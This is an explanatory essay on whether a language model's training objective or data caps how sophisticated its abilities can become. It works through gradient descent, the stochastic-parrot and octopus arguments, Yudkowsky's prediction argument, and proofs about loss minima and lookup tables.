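# Whether a learner's training task or data limits how sophisticated its solutions can become

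## What a training task is, and where a limit could come from

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Developers make one by running it over trillions of words and adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began this way. People often conclude that such narrow training must produce a narrow program. They argue that a program trained only to predict text can't understand more than prediction requires, and that training only on human writing keeps it from going beyond what humans wrote.

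Suppose a system is trained only to predict the next word of physics textbooks. Could it come to understand physics, or would it learn only how physics textbooks sound?

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a training task need not limit how sophisticated a learner's solutions become. Its example is a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question no one has answered before. To predict the professor's answer, a program would have to work out what the professor worked out. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind takes the opposite view, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He points out that AI systems typically learn from the gap between prediction and outcome, and that physicists before Einstein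 saw almost no gap. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation, and astronomers had attributed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet. With no error to reduce, nothing would push a learner towards general relativity.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, and the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, got 98% of the final answers right. This result doesn't settle the matter, because Astra is very different from the textbook predictor in the question. It could search the literature and run code, and its training went well beyond predicting the text of physics books. The score shows that some mixture of data, training and machinery is enough to reach the answers, but not which of these matters. Separating their effects requires knowing what training consists of.

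### How a network learns to predict

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

The smallest possible "network" has one parameter, *w*. This one predicts how far a spring stretches when a weight hangs on it, using the formula stretch = *w* × weight, and *w* starts at 1. In the first training example, a weight of 2 newtons stretches the spring 6 centimetres. The network predicts 2 centimetres, which is 4 short. Squaring that error gives the *loss*, 16, a number that is zero when the prediction is perfect and large when it is bad. Calculus shows that the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is −16, which means that raising *w* a little lowers the loss. Training therefore raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size, say a twentieth, to 1.8. The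 next prediction is 3.6 centimetres, and the loss drops to 5.76. As these steps repeat, *w* settles at 3, the right value for this spring.

That loop is *gradient descent*, and training a language model uses the same loop to adjust all its parameters at once. The *objective* is the number that training lowers, or raises in kinds of training where the number is a reward. The *training task* consists of the inputs the learner receives, the outputs it has to give, and how those outputs are scored.

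For text, software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Say the model has received "the force on a falling stone equals its mass times its". It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The textbook continues with "acceleration", so the loss is small if the model gave "acceleration" a high probability and large if it didn't. Every parameter then shifts slightly in the direction that would have made "acceleration" more likely. The process repeats for trillions more tokens. This is *next-token prediction*. Nobody labels the text with grammar or laws of physics, and the model gets no credit for sounding right in general. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of medical reports, where training scores the exact next word in each particular report, so gibberish with a medical flavour does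 badly.

Next-token prediction is the standard objective for the first stage of training, but other objectives can use the same text. *RLP* (2025), which proposes adding a reward to this stage, lists some, such as filling in words hidden in the middle of a passage.

The phrase "next-token prediction" also covers two different processes, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that people confuse them. During training, the model always receives the true text so far, even if it would have predicted something else. In use, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from its own output. A popular worry about language models is that small errors accumulate during use. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake within 200 tokens is above 85%. The model may still have learned excellent predictions,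 and a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct the mistakes.

### The later stages

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish everything they do in training, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage for one family of its models. *Pretraining* is next-token prediction on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and scientific documents. A shorter "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens, including some worked reasoning, that the developers picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Further training on long documents completes the *base model*, which continues whatever text you give it.

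The next stage of training uses demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. The data is mostly what changes. The objective hardly does, because the model still learns to give high probability to each token of the response (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The Olmo developers then train the model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse.

The last stage is reward, and it works differently. One program has the model write its own attempts at a problem. A second program then updates the parameters on those attempts, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes in a study of Olmo 3's energy use, so that attempts with a high reward become likelier. The reward can come from another neural network that has learned which of two answers people prefer, or from a simple rule that compares the final answer with a known one. *Reinforcement Learning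 on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes both. With the rule, nobody has to supply a good solution, only a way to recognise a right answer. The Olmo developers also threw out problems that the model solved too often, because they carried too little learning signal. (If every attempt earns the same reward, there is nothing to prefer.)

Most of the training of the larger Olmo 3 model was plain prediction. Training the base took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about 9. The gap is far wider by volume of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the later stages against 5.93 trillion for pretraining, which is less than 1%. But a small share of the text can make a large difference to behaviour. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026)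 that she has used models that had only been through the prediction stage and found them nothing like today's products.

Reward training makes it hard to tell where a limit comes from, because it changes the data along with the objective. The model's own attempts become training material, and each score carries information about which answers are right. For example, GPT-1900's developer used only text from before 1900 for the first stage of training. In a later reward stage, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model has to reason about observations, such as the photoelectric effect, that nineteenth-century physics fails to explain. If its reasoning about physics improves, you can't tell from the final model alone whether the reward or the observations in the prompts caused the improvement.

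### What the objective leaves open

An objective scores a network's outputs but doesn't dictate how the network produces them. With one parameter and one spring there is only one way to do well, but with billions of parameters there are a great many, some of them strange. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude to see how it predicts where a line of text will break, which is purely a next-token problem. They found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by, in effect, rotating the curve. The objective didn't specify this method. The philosopher Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers build these systems by next-token prediction but denies that this makes them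 "just" next-token predictors.

This shows only that the training task doesn't determine what the network computes internally. The network's solution may be more sophisticated than the task seems to require, but it may just as well be simpler. A *shortcut* is a solution that scores well in training without using the structure the task was meant to teach. When several solutions fit the training data equally well, a learner tends towards some of them over others, and this tendency is called its *inductive bias*.

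### Three places a limit could sit

A pupil is learning to add from worksheets that contain only sums with totals below 100, with the full answers at the back. Her teacher marks only the last digit of each answer. She has no paper for working, so she does the sums in her head. At the end of term, she is asked for 478 + 356 and gets it wrong. The sums she practised, the way she was marked, or having to work in her head could have held her back.

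An *objective limit* is a ceiling that disappears when the objective changes but the data and the learner stay the same. Suppose a teacher marks only the last digit of each answer. On 27 + 35, a pupil can add 7 and 5, write a 2, put any digit in front of it, and get full marks. To test whether this shortcut is due to the marking, the teacher can give the same pupil the same worksheets but mark whole answers. If she then gets right a big sum that she used to get wrong, she had reached an objective limit.

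Suppose she still fails, always getting 27 + 35 right but answering 20 for 80 + 40. Her answers are consistent with everything she has seen. No total on the worksheets reaches 100, so ordinary addition and addition that drops the hundreds agree on every problem. No marking scheme or cleverer pupil could distinguish the two rules using those sheets. This is a *data limit*, a limit that remains whatever the objective or learner, because the data do not contain or do not determine what is needed. Adding a worksheet with larger totals would remove this one.

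Most children would say 120 because their inductive bias fills the gap left by the worksheets. If the teacher had been teaching arithmetic on a clock with 100 hours, the same children with the same worksheets would have been wrong. A data limit is therefore a limit on what the data can guarantee, and a learner with the right inductive bias may still guess well.

Now she is given the larger totals and marked on her whole answers. She manages 478 + 356 but fails on eight-digit sums because she loses track of the carries. If pencil and paper fix the problem, the ceiling was a *learner limit*, one that comes from the learner's architecture, size, computing budget or built-in preferences. Size alone can impose such a limit. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a very small model might never get past medical-tinged gibberish, however many reports it trained on.

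This intervention test can miss a cause when there is more than one ceiling. If the marking and the worksheets are both at fault, better marking alone won't help with 80 + 40, and a careless experimenter would conclude that the marking was not at fault. More than one change may also lift the same ceiling. A curious pupil who worked out whole answers for her own satisfaction would have got past the bad marking too. So the test can show that a change is enough to lift a ceiling, but not that it is the only change that would.

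Even so, it helps to separate the claims in arguments like Zahavy's, because they point to different limits that need different remedies. "No error, no correction" is a claim about the objective. But The Decoder reports that Zahavy also traces Einstein's leap to imagining the bodily feeling of free fall. That suggests a limit in the data, if text lacks such experience, or in the learner, if it can't simulate it.

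Bachmann and Nagarajan ran something close to the full test on real networks. In their task, several roads lead out from a central town on a map and never meet again. The network receives a shuffled list of road segments, the starting point and a goal at the end of one road, and has to write out the route. The easy method is to trace the route backwards from the goal. During training, though, the network is given the correct route so far, so from the second stop onwards it can look up the one segment that leads on. The networks learned this look-up but never learned to choose the first turning. They fitted as many as 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than chance, which is about one in five when there are five roads.

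Changing the learner didn't help. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, failed, and so did a rival design called Mamba. More data wouldn't help either, because the look-up fits any number of maps, though this is an argument, since nobody can run the experiment with infinite data. Changing the task helped. When the route so far was blanked out, some networks solved some of the easier maps, though in most cases they couldn't fit even the training examples. When the task was to give the route in reverse, even small networks that started from random parameters succeeded.

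By the definition above, that is an objective limit. Yet the *optimum* for next-token prediction, meaning the solution that scores best whether or not training can find it, would have chosen the right first turning. Gradient descent didn't reach that solution. It is easy to confuse a solution that the objective doesn't require with one that training doesn't find, and only the first would support the claim that predicting text requires too little.

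### What counts as sophisticated

"Understanding" is too vague to measure directly, so "sophistication" here means three things that can be checked. The most basic is success on new problems, such as a sum that wasn't on a pupil's worksheet. *Transfer* is more demanding. It is success on problems that need the same idea as the practised ones but a different procedure, as when a pupil who has practised carrying at 10 has to carry from seconds to minutes at 60. The most demanding is recovery of the rules behind the data. For a neural network, testing this means looking for a *world model*, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced the data.

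A learner can predict well without finding the laws that explain what it predicts. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* uses the example of Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses predict where the planets will be, but Newton's laws explain why, and they also cover cannonballs and tides. A learner could predict the planets' positions very accurately and still be unable to predict a cannonball's path.

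Astra's 98% is strong evidence of success on new problems but weaker evidence of transfer, because many of the problems adapt a calculation from a published paper. Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out that some answers leaked, since some contributors had used AI tools. They distinguish solving a well-posed problem from building theories and choosing the right questions. Final answers also reveal little about the model's internal rules.

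A low score can be as misleading as a high one, because it may reflect flaws in the test rather than a limit of the model. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck several physics tests. On one of the hardest, CritPt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 32.3% on 70 problems. On the 54 that the physicists checked and kept, it scored 87.5%. Most of the difference came from how the answers were graded. Before any questions were repaired, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the physicists examined.

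Consciousness is a separate question, because a system could recover every rule behind its data and we still wouldn't know whether it feels anything. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), discusses consciousness under its own heading, apart from language understanding and world models.

Evidence about where the limits are comes from several kinds of work. Mathematicians have proved results about perfect predictors and about what data can determine. Experimenters have changed the objective or the data while holding the rest fixed, looked for rules inside networks, and tracked what reward adds. Other evidence comes from what current AI systems can do and from long-running research on people, who also learn a good deal from words and exercises.

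## The argument that predicting text caps understanding, and the replies

People who say that a text predictor can't understand much usually give one of two reasons. Some say that text leaves out what a learner would need, so no change of objective could help. Others say that predicting the next word requires so little that a learner never has to use what the text does contain. The two arguments often appear together, but they rest on different premises and need different replies.

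### Text as form without meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the data version its best-known statement. (NLU is natural language understanding.) Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model trains only on *form*, the marks and sounds of language.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. A learner that only ever meets one side of a relation can't learn the relation.
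4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The "something outside language" is mainly *communicative intent*, what a speaker is trying to get across. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can evoke, and they define understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a particular window. Text contains only the expressions, without the intents.

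So far this says nothing about what a model can do. To get a cap on abilities, the argument needs two more steps:

5. Some tasks are impossible without meaning.
6. So a language model will fail at them.

Bender and Koller support these steps with a thought experiment, the octopus test. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar-looking messages. Later, a bear chases A, who begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has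 no idea what sticks or bears are, and Bender and Koller conclude that it can't help.

Bender and Koller also gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model trained only to predict the next token. One of its five continuations advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Given "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could do this sum.

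That judgement hasn't held up. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), gives solving mathematical problems as an example of what can arise from text prediction alone. Later models were bigger than GPT-2 and read more text, but the text was still only form, so GPT-2's failure to add three and five wasn't due to the lack of something outside language. A failure that seems to come from the data can come from the learner's own limits.

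The octopus story mixes several difficulties, so Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. Someone then asks it what a program outputs. In the other, a model trains on English text and on photographs that nobody has matched with the text, and someone asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair, and their point is that the training data lacks what the tests ask for.

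The Java example is weaker than it looks because shared code contains unit tests, short checks that record what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary. Next-token prediction scores the recorded result like every other token, so a model does worse whenever it can't work out what the program returns, even if no one has told it what a unit test is. The photographs are a better example, because nothing in the text matches the word "jumping" to a pattern of pixels.

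A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took the argument to a much larger audience in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about other things, such as environmental costs and the biases in web text, but its name for a language model, a *stochastic parrot*, stuck. The term describes a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by their probabilities, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) Bender, Gebru and colleagues also point out that models were passing tests of language understanding by using shortcuts. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, a leading language model of the time, did surprisingly well on a test of judging arguments until researchers added negated versions of the items and its score fell to chance. This shows that BERT used a shortcut on that test, but not whether a model trained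 on form has to use one.

### Replies to the data version

The premise that models train only on form is now the most out of date. *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a critique of the parrot paper, argues that the form-only argument applies to no major model since 2023. Later training stages use people's preferences and checks on whether an answer is right, and many models now train on images as well. Bender and Koller could accept this, because they say a system might learn some meaning if its data also included, for example, photographs or signs of whether a message had succeeded. Their argument is about models that have only been pretrained on text. It still matters, because pretraining supplies most of the text that a current model learns from.

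Philosophers have mostly disputed the definition of meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions, which differ partly over whether meaning is inferential (how a word connects with other words and thoughts) or referential (what it picks out in the world). Millière and Buckner report an argument that text can supply inferential meaning. Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, but the phrase is meaningful because of its links with ideas such as energy and friction, and text is full of such links. They doubt that this settles the question, because it isn't clear that statistical connections between words amount to inferences, and an influential version of the inferential theory also required links to perception and action.

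Some philosophers argue that a model can borrow reference from the people who wrote its training data. You can talk about Aristotle without having met him, because your use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had. A model's use of the name may go back the same way. The usual objection is that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

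If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's answer to a physics problem is a string of marks with no literal meaning, but a physicist could still read it, check it and find it correct. Their conclusion doesn't limit a model's ability to solve new problems, apply what it has learned to other tasks or recover the rules behind its data.

Bender and Koller reason similarly about translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without sentences paired with their translations. Bender and Koller write that if such programs ever became as accurate as those trained on paired sentences, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is a legitimate way to use the word "understanding", but if a task stops requiring understanding as soon as a model can do it, we can't use the argument to predict which tasks a model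 will fail.

That leaves the premise about seeing one side of a relation, which does make a claim about what learners can achieve. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply that knowledge of the world doesn't require direct contact with it. People who have measured things write down what they found, and a reader can reason onwards from there without repeating the measurements. Text is therefore not a random arrangement of marks. The world shaped it, by way of the people who wrote it. (Blind people's knowledge of colour is a real case of learning about something largely through other people's words.)

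Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This follows only if the octopus learns by memorising. There are also infinitely many sums, but a pupil who has learned to carry can do any of them, given enough paper. Whether a learner finds a rule like that depends on its inductive bias and on whether the text is enough to determine the rule, and neither can be settled from the octopus story. The octopus has also overheard mostly trivial notes about daily life, whereas language models are trained on text that includes survival manuals.

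Bender hasn't withdrawn the metaphor, though she objects to how people use it. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026), she writes that she would never call "AI" a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a description of any technology. She adds that the paper, which came two years before ChatGPT, was about the drive for ever larger language models. According to AInauten's summary of a later interview, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026), she holds that these models produce fluent language without understanding it, and says she never meant the name as an insult. At least one sympathiser has moved further from the metaphor. The newsletter essay *On Flocks* describes *agents*, systems in which models carry out tasks over many steps, as "stochastic flocks" rather than parrots.

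### Plausibility as all the task asks for

The objective version can grant that text is full of information about the world. It says that training gives a model no reason to use it:

1. Training scores a model only on the probability it gives to the next token.
2. Scoring well takes only a sense of which words are plausible, and never more ability than the writers of the text had.
3. Training gives a model no abilities beyond those that scoring well takes.
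4. So a language model learns plausibility, and it can't outgrow its authors.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an article on nonsite.org, compares a language model's use of online posts to counting how often the word "and" occurs in philosophy books. Kant's books can supply data for the count, and it makes no difference that Kant was expressing thoughts. According to the article, online posts likewise serve a language model purely as data about which words follow which.

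The comparison between predicting Kant's next word and counting his uses of "and" fails because the count ignores nearly everything else in the book. If all of Kant's words were shuffled, the count would stay the same, but the next word would become almost unpredictable, partly because the shuffling would destroy his argument. A predictor can improve at first by learning grammar and Kant's favourite phrases, but at some point it can improve further only by following the argument.

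*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting human writing can demand more than human ability. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer known for warning about advanced AI.) For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Its author picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote "8633, 89, 97". A model reading from left to right gets 8633 first and has to find the factors to predict what comes next. This is tedious but doable for small numbers. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method lets today's computers factor the product in a reasonable time, so the primes are practically impossible to predict.

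Much ordinary text is harder to predict than it was to write. Researchers learn the results they report by running the experiment, but a model has to work them out from the description of the method. News stories report events that nobody foresaw. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor who types "the biopsy showed" and can copy the rest from the laboratory's report, while a predictor has only the symptoms to go on. Human mistakes don't make the task easier either. Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture an actress who knows you so well that she can predict your errors and play them on stage without being prone to them herself.

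These examples refute the claim that predicting a text never takes more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky also calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's task is harder than being an actual human, but several readers thought this claim was too strong.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in the first comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, agreed that a predictor could eventually become much smarter than a person. But he pointed out that the difficulty of a *perfect* score is weak evidence about systems that are nowhere near one. He thought that matching GPT-4's score at predicting text is probably much easier than matching a human's performance at human tasks. An example from the same discussion is a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which is very hard,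 but a program that plays at random still wins a third of the time, so having been trained on this game doesn't show that a program is capable.

Another commenter objected that people also have an open-ended prediction task, such as predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in the retina. Predicting it perfectly would mean foreseeing everything you will ever look at, including web pages, so it is as hard as predicting the internet. An ordinary person's level of prediction is far easier to reach. Yudkowsky compares perfect prediction of text with ordinary human performance, and by that standard almost any task is harder than being human.

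This objection refutes the comparison but not the main point, as the objector accepts. Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion read the post as claiming only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and Yudkowsky endorsed a similar reading. A model that predicts as well as the best human would still lower its loss by predicting better.

Nobody in the exchange established that a model will improve that far, and a demanding task doesn't guarantee that it will. Lists of prime factors make up a tiny fraction of the web, so a model that never learns to factor loses almost nothing on its overall score. Yudkowsky himself notes that a GPT has a limited number of steps to predict text that someone may have spent hours composing, and says it obviously won't manage large primes. Even where the objective rewards the right solution, gradient descent may miss it, as happened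 with Bachmann and Nagarajan's road maps.

Christiano also asked whether a model's ability comes partly from copying reasoning steps that people have written down, which the objective alone can't tell us. One test is to have a model predict how a news story will turn out, then have it predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If its forecast is better the second way, some of its ability comes from copying such steps. The model may still combine them in new ways, but it depends on its training data containing useful ones.

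### Does the objective describe the mind?

The remaining premise is that training gives a model only the abilities it needs to score well. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that this way of thinking confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, and it produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting the next sensory input. Those brains then learned to do mathematics, but someone carrying the one in a sum isn't thinking about having children and doesn't feel as if they are predicting anything. A monk can even use a brain that evolved for reproduction to choose celibacy. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly shaped what goes on inside a model but doesn't describe it.

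Alexander admits that the evolution analogy is slightly off. Evolution corresponds to the companies that design AI systems, while next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of sensory input. That closer analogy depends on the theory that brains learn mainly by prediction, which neuroscientists haven't established. The evolution analogy doesn't need that theory, and it still shows that a narrow objective can produce abilities that a description of the objective wouldn't mention.

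The analogy with evolution is a good answer to the claim that a narrow objective must produce a narrow mind, but it doesn't show that a rich mind is likely in any particular case. Selection for reproduction has worked on the ancestors of jellyfish for as long as on ours without giving jellyfish the ability to do algebra. People also learn most of their mathematics from other people, within a lifetime, so their ability depends a good deal on the learner and the data as well as the objective.

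In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term *redescription fallacy* for the mistake of arguing that a system can't have an ability because a simpler description also fits what it does. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers hitting strings, and the same reasoning applies to a brain described as a collection of firing neurons. Saying that a system "only predicts the next token" has the same defect unless somebody adds a reason why a next-token predictor couldn't have the ability in question. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski quotes, maintains that with a good enough model, many tasks that demand intelligence in humans reduce to next-token prediction. If so, we can infer very little about what a system can't do from the fact that it predicts the next token.

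Not every critic commits this fallacy. Bender and Koller give a reason for the limit, that the data lacks something, so a reply to them has to address the data. Mathematicians can also prove that a given network design cannot solve certain problems without some change. Millière and Buckner (2026) accept such proofs as a legitimate way to find a learner's limits before training.

Millière and Buckner's survey also describes a more careful argument related to the objective version. On many theories, an internal state represents something only if it has the *function* of tracking that thing, and it gets this function from whatever process selected it. Training on next-token prediction selects states that help to predict words. It might well favour a state that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural, but it is less clear whether it could give a state the function of tracking rainstorms.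 Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem* about the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a network computes with. According to the survey, they answer that later training on human preferences can supply such functions, even if next-token prediction looks unsuited to doing so.

If tracking a storm's path helps a model predict weather reports, training will favour a network that tracks it. Philosophers can disagree about whether the resulting state is about storms or about words for storms, but the model's forecasts will be equally good either way. Their disagreement therefore matters less to how sophisticated the model can become than it seems.

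### What could test the premises

Whether a body of text determines what produced it is partly a mathematical question, so proofs can help test the premise that a learner can't recover a relation from one side of it. Proofs can also show what information perfect prediction would require, though such a result doesn't show how much of it a real network learns.

Experiments that change only the training objective, or only the data, can separate the two versions of the argument. Training a model on the work of weak players or error-prone writers can show whether it can surpass them. Researchers can test the claim that prediction teaches a model only to produce plausible text by looking for learned rules inside networks. Training with rewards can also take a model past a limit that remained after training on prediction, though it changes the data as well as the objective.

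When a current AI system does something that supposedly requires more than text can teach, either text was enough or the system learned what it needed from the rest of its training. Research on what people learn from words tests whether knowing about a thing requires direct contact with it, but those learners have bodies and other senses. Mathematics teaching bears on the premise that learners gain no more than their task demands, because students who practise a narrow procedure sometimes, but not always, learn the idea behind it.

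## What can be proved about perfect prediction and about data

No real language model predicts text perfectly, but knowing what perfect prediction would require helps show whether the training objective limits what a model learns. The objective would be a limit if perfect prediction required only a sense of which words are plausible, but if it requires much more, any limit must come from something else.

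### The lowest possible loss

When a model gives probability *q* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if *q* is 1, 0.693 if *q* is one half, and 2.303 if *q* is one tenth. Loss is measured in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that in some body of text "The coin landed" continues with "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time. A model that assigns 50% to each has a loss of 0.693 every time. A model that assigns 70% to heads and 30% to tails has a loss of 0.357 on heads and 1.204 on tails, which averages 0.611. If the model instead assigns 90% to heads, the average loss rises to 0.765, because the loss on tails rises to 2.303.

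The same holds for any source. Write *p*(*x*) for how often the source produces *x* and *q*(*x*) for the model's probability. The average loss is the sum of *p*(*x*) × ln(1/*q*(*x*)) over every possible *x*, and a line of algebra splits it in two:

average loss = sum of *p*(*x*) ln(1/*p*(*x*)) + sum of *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

The first sum is the *entropy* of the source. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't lower it. The second is the *divergence* of the model from the source, which is zero if the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, so the loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the source's. The model that gave heads and tails a half each has a loss of 0.693, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.082 is divergence.

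This applies to whole texts as well as single tokens because of the *chain rule* of probability. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If 10% of texts begin with "The", 2% of those continue with "coin", and 5% of those continue with "landed", then one text in 10,000 begins "The coin landed". The chain rule applies to any distribution over texts, so predicting one token at a time doesn't restrict the kind of text a model can represent.

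Cao and Vempala (2025) show in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that the next-token loss summed over a document equals, on average, the entropy of the source's distribution over whole documents plus the model's divergence from that distribution. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore write entire proofs and laboratory reports with the same frequencies as its source. If nearly all of the source's proofs were valid, nearly all of the predictor's would be too, but it would also make the source's mistakes at the same rate.

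All this ignores computing time. Yudkowsky's example is text that gives a product of two primes and then the primes. Cao and Vempala prove that, if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, any efficient program that writes such texts one token at a time from left to right must get almost all of them wrong once the numbers are long enough. So no practical network could be the perfect predictor, even though that predictor exists mathematically.

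### What a good predictor has to get right

Cao and Vempala's main theorem covers a more practical case, the best predictor of a limited size. It concerns tests that read the genuine beginning of a document and the next *k* tokens, then either flag the continuation or let it pass. A test might flag bad grammar or wrong sums, for example. Its *advantage* is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than genuine ones, averaged over all positions in the text. Under the theorem, minimising next-token loss with a network of suitable size gives a model against which no test up to a chosen size and running time has an advantage above a chosen level, ε. The network must be larger for larger *k*, larger tests or smaller ε, but its size doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

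The proof turns any successful test into a better model. Suppose a test for wrong sums has advantage α. A slightly larger network could contain both the old model and the test, and lower the probability of every continuation the test flags. Cao and Vempala show that this reduces the loss by at least α²/4*k* per token. So if the best network of the next size up hardly improves on the current one, no test with a large advantage can exist. This holds even if nobody knows the test or trains against it. The loss can fall by a fixed amount only a limited number of times before it reaches its minimum, so if a size is chosen at random, the next size up will bring little improvement nine times out of ten.

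This counts against the argument that prediction requires only plausibility. If the training text consists of correct derivations and a small network can check them, then a test can flag wrong derivations. A model that minimises the loss has to avoid them, at least within *k* tokens, even if they would look plausible to a casual reader.

However, the theorem is about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text step by step, and not about Transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for the network's size, which gradient descent often doesn't, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's road maps showed. The network's running time may grow exponentially with *k*, since the construction tries every possible continuation. The loss is averaged over everything the source could produce, so the theorem doesn't establish how many documents a developer would need.

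Averaging the loss over all tokens also makes a rarely used skill count for little. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that a model can work out only with a particular skill. A model without the skill gives each of the ten digits equal probability, so its loss on that token is 2.303 nats. If it learns the skill and becomes certain of the digit, its average loss falls by 2.303/10,000, or about 0.00023 nats. Raising its probability for every correct token from 50% to 50.01% would reduce the average loss by about as much.

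Cao and Vempala's guarantee is just as easy to satisfy without the skill. A model that guesses is wrong nine times in ten, but only at one position in 10,000, so a test that looks at one token at a time and catches every wrong digit has an advantage of 0.00009. To exclude such a model, ε has to be smaller than that. The theorem's bound on the network's size grows with 1/ε⁴, which means that lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound by 100 million. Perfect prediction requires the skill, but a model can come extremely close to perfect without it. (It may still learn the skill, especially if commoner tasks need some of the same steps.)

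### The best solution on a finite corpus is a lookup table

Developers have only a finite collection of the text a source could produce, and a simple lookup table achieves the lowest possible loss on that collection. For each context in the collection, the table records how often each token came next and uses those fractions as probabilities. If "the force on a falling" occurs four times, three times before "stone" and once before "apple", the table gives 75% and 25%. If a forty-word context occurs once, the table gives 100% to the token that followed it. The table has no entry for a context that never occurred.

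So the solution with the lowest training loss memorises the corpus perfectly and cannot handle anything new. The usual argument is that a model learns no more than its objective requires. If that were literally true, a model trained on a finite corpus would learn nothing beyond this table, and could not answer any question that wasn't already in its training text.

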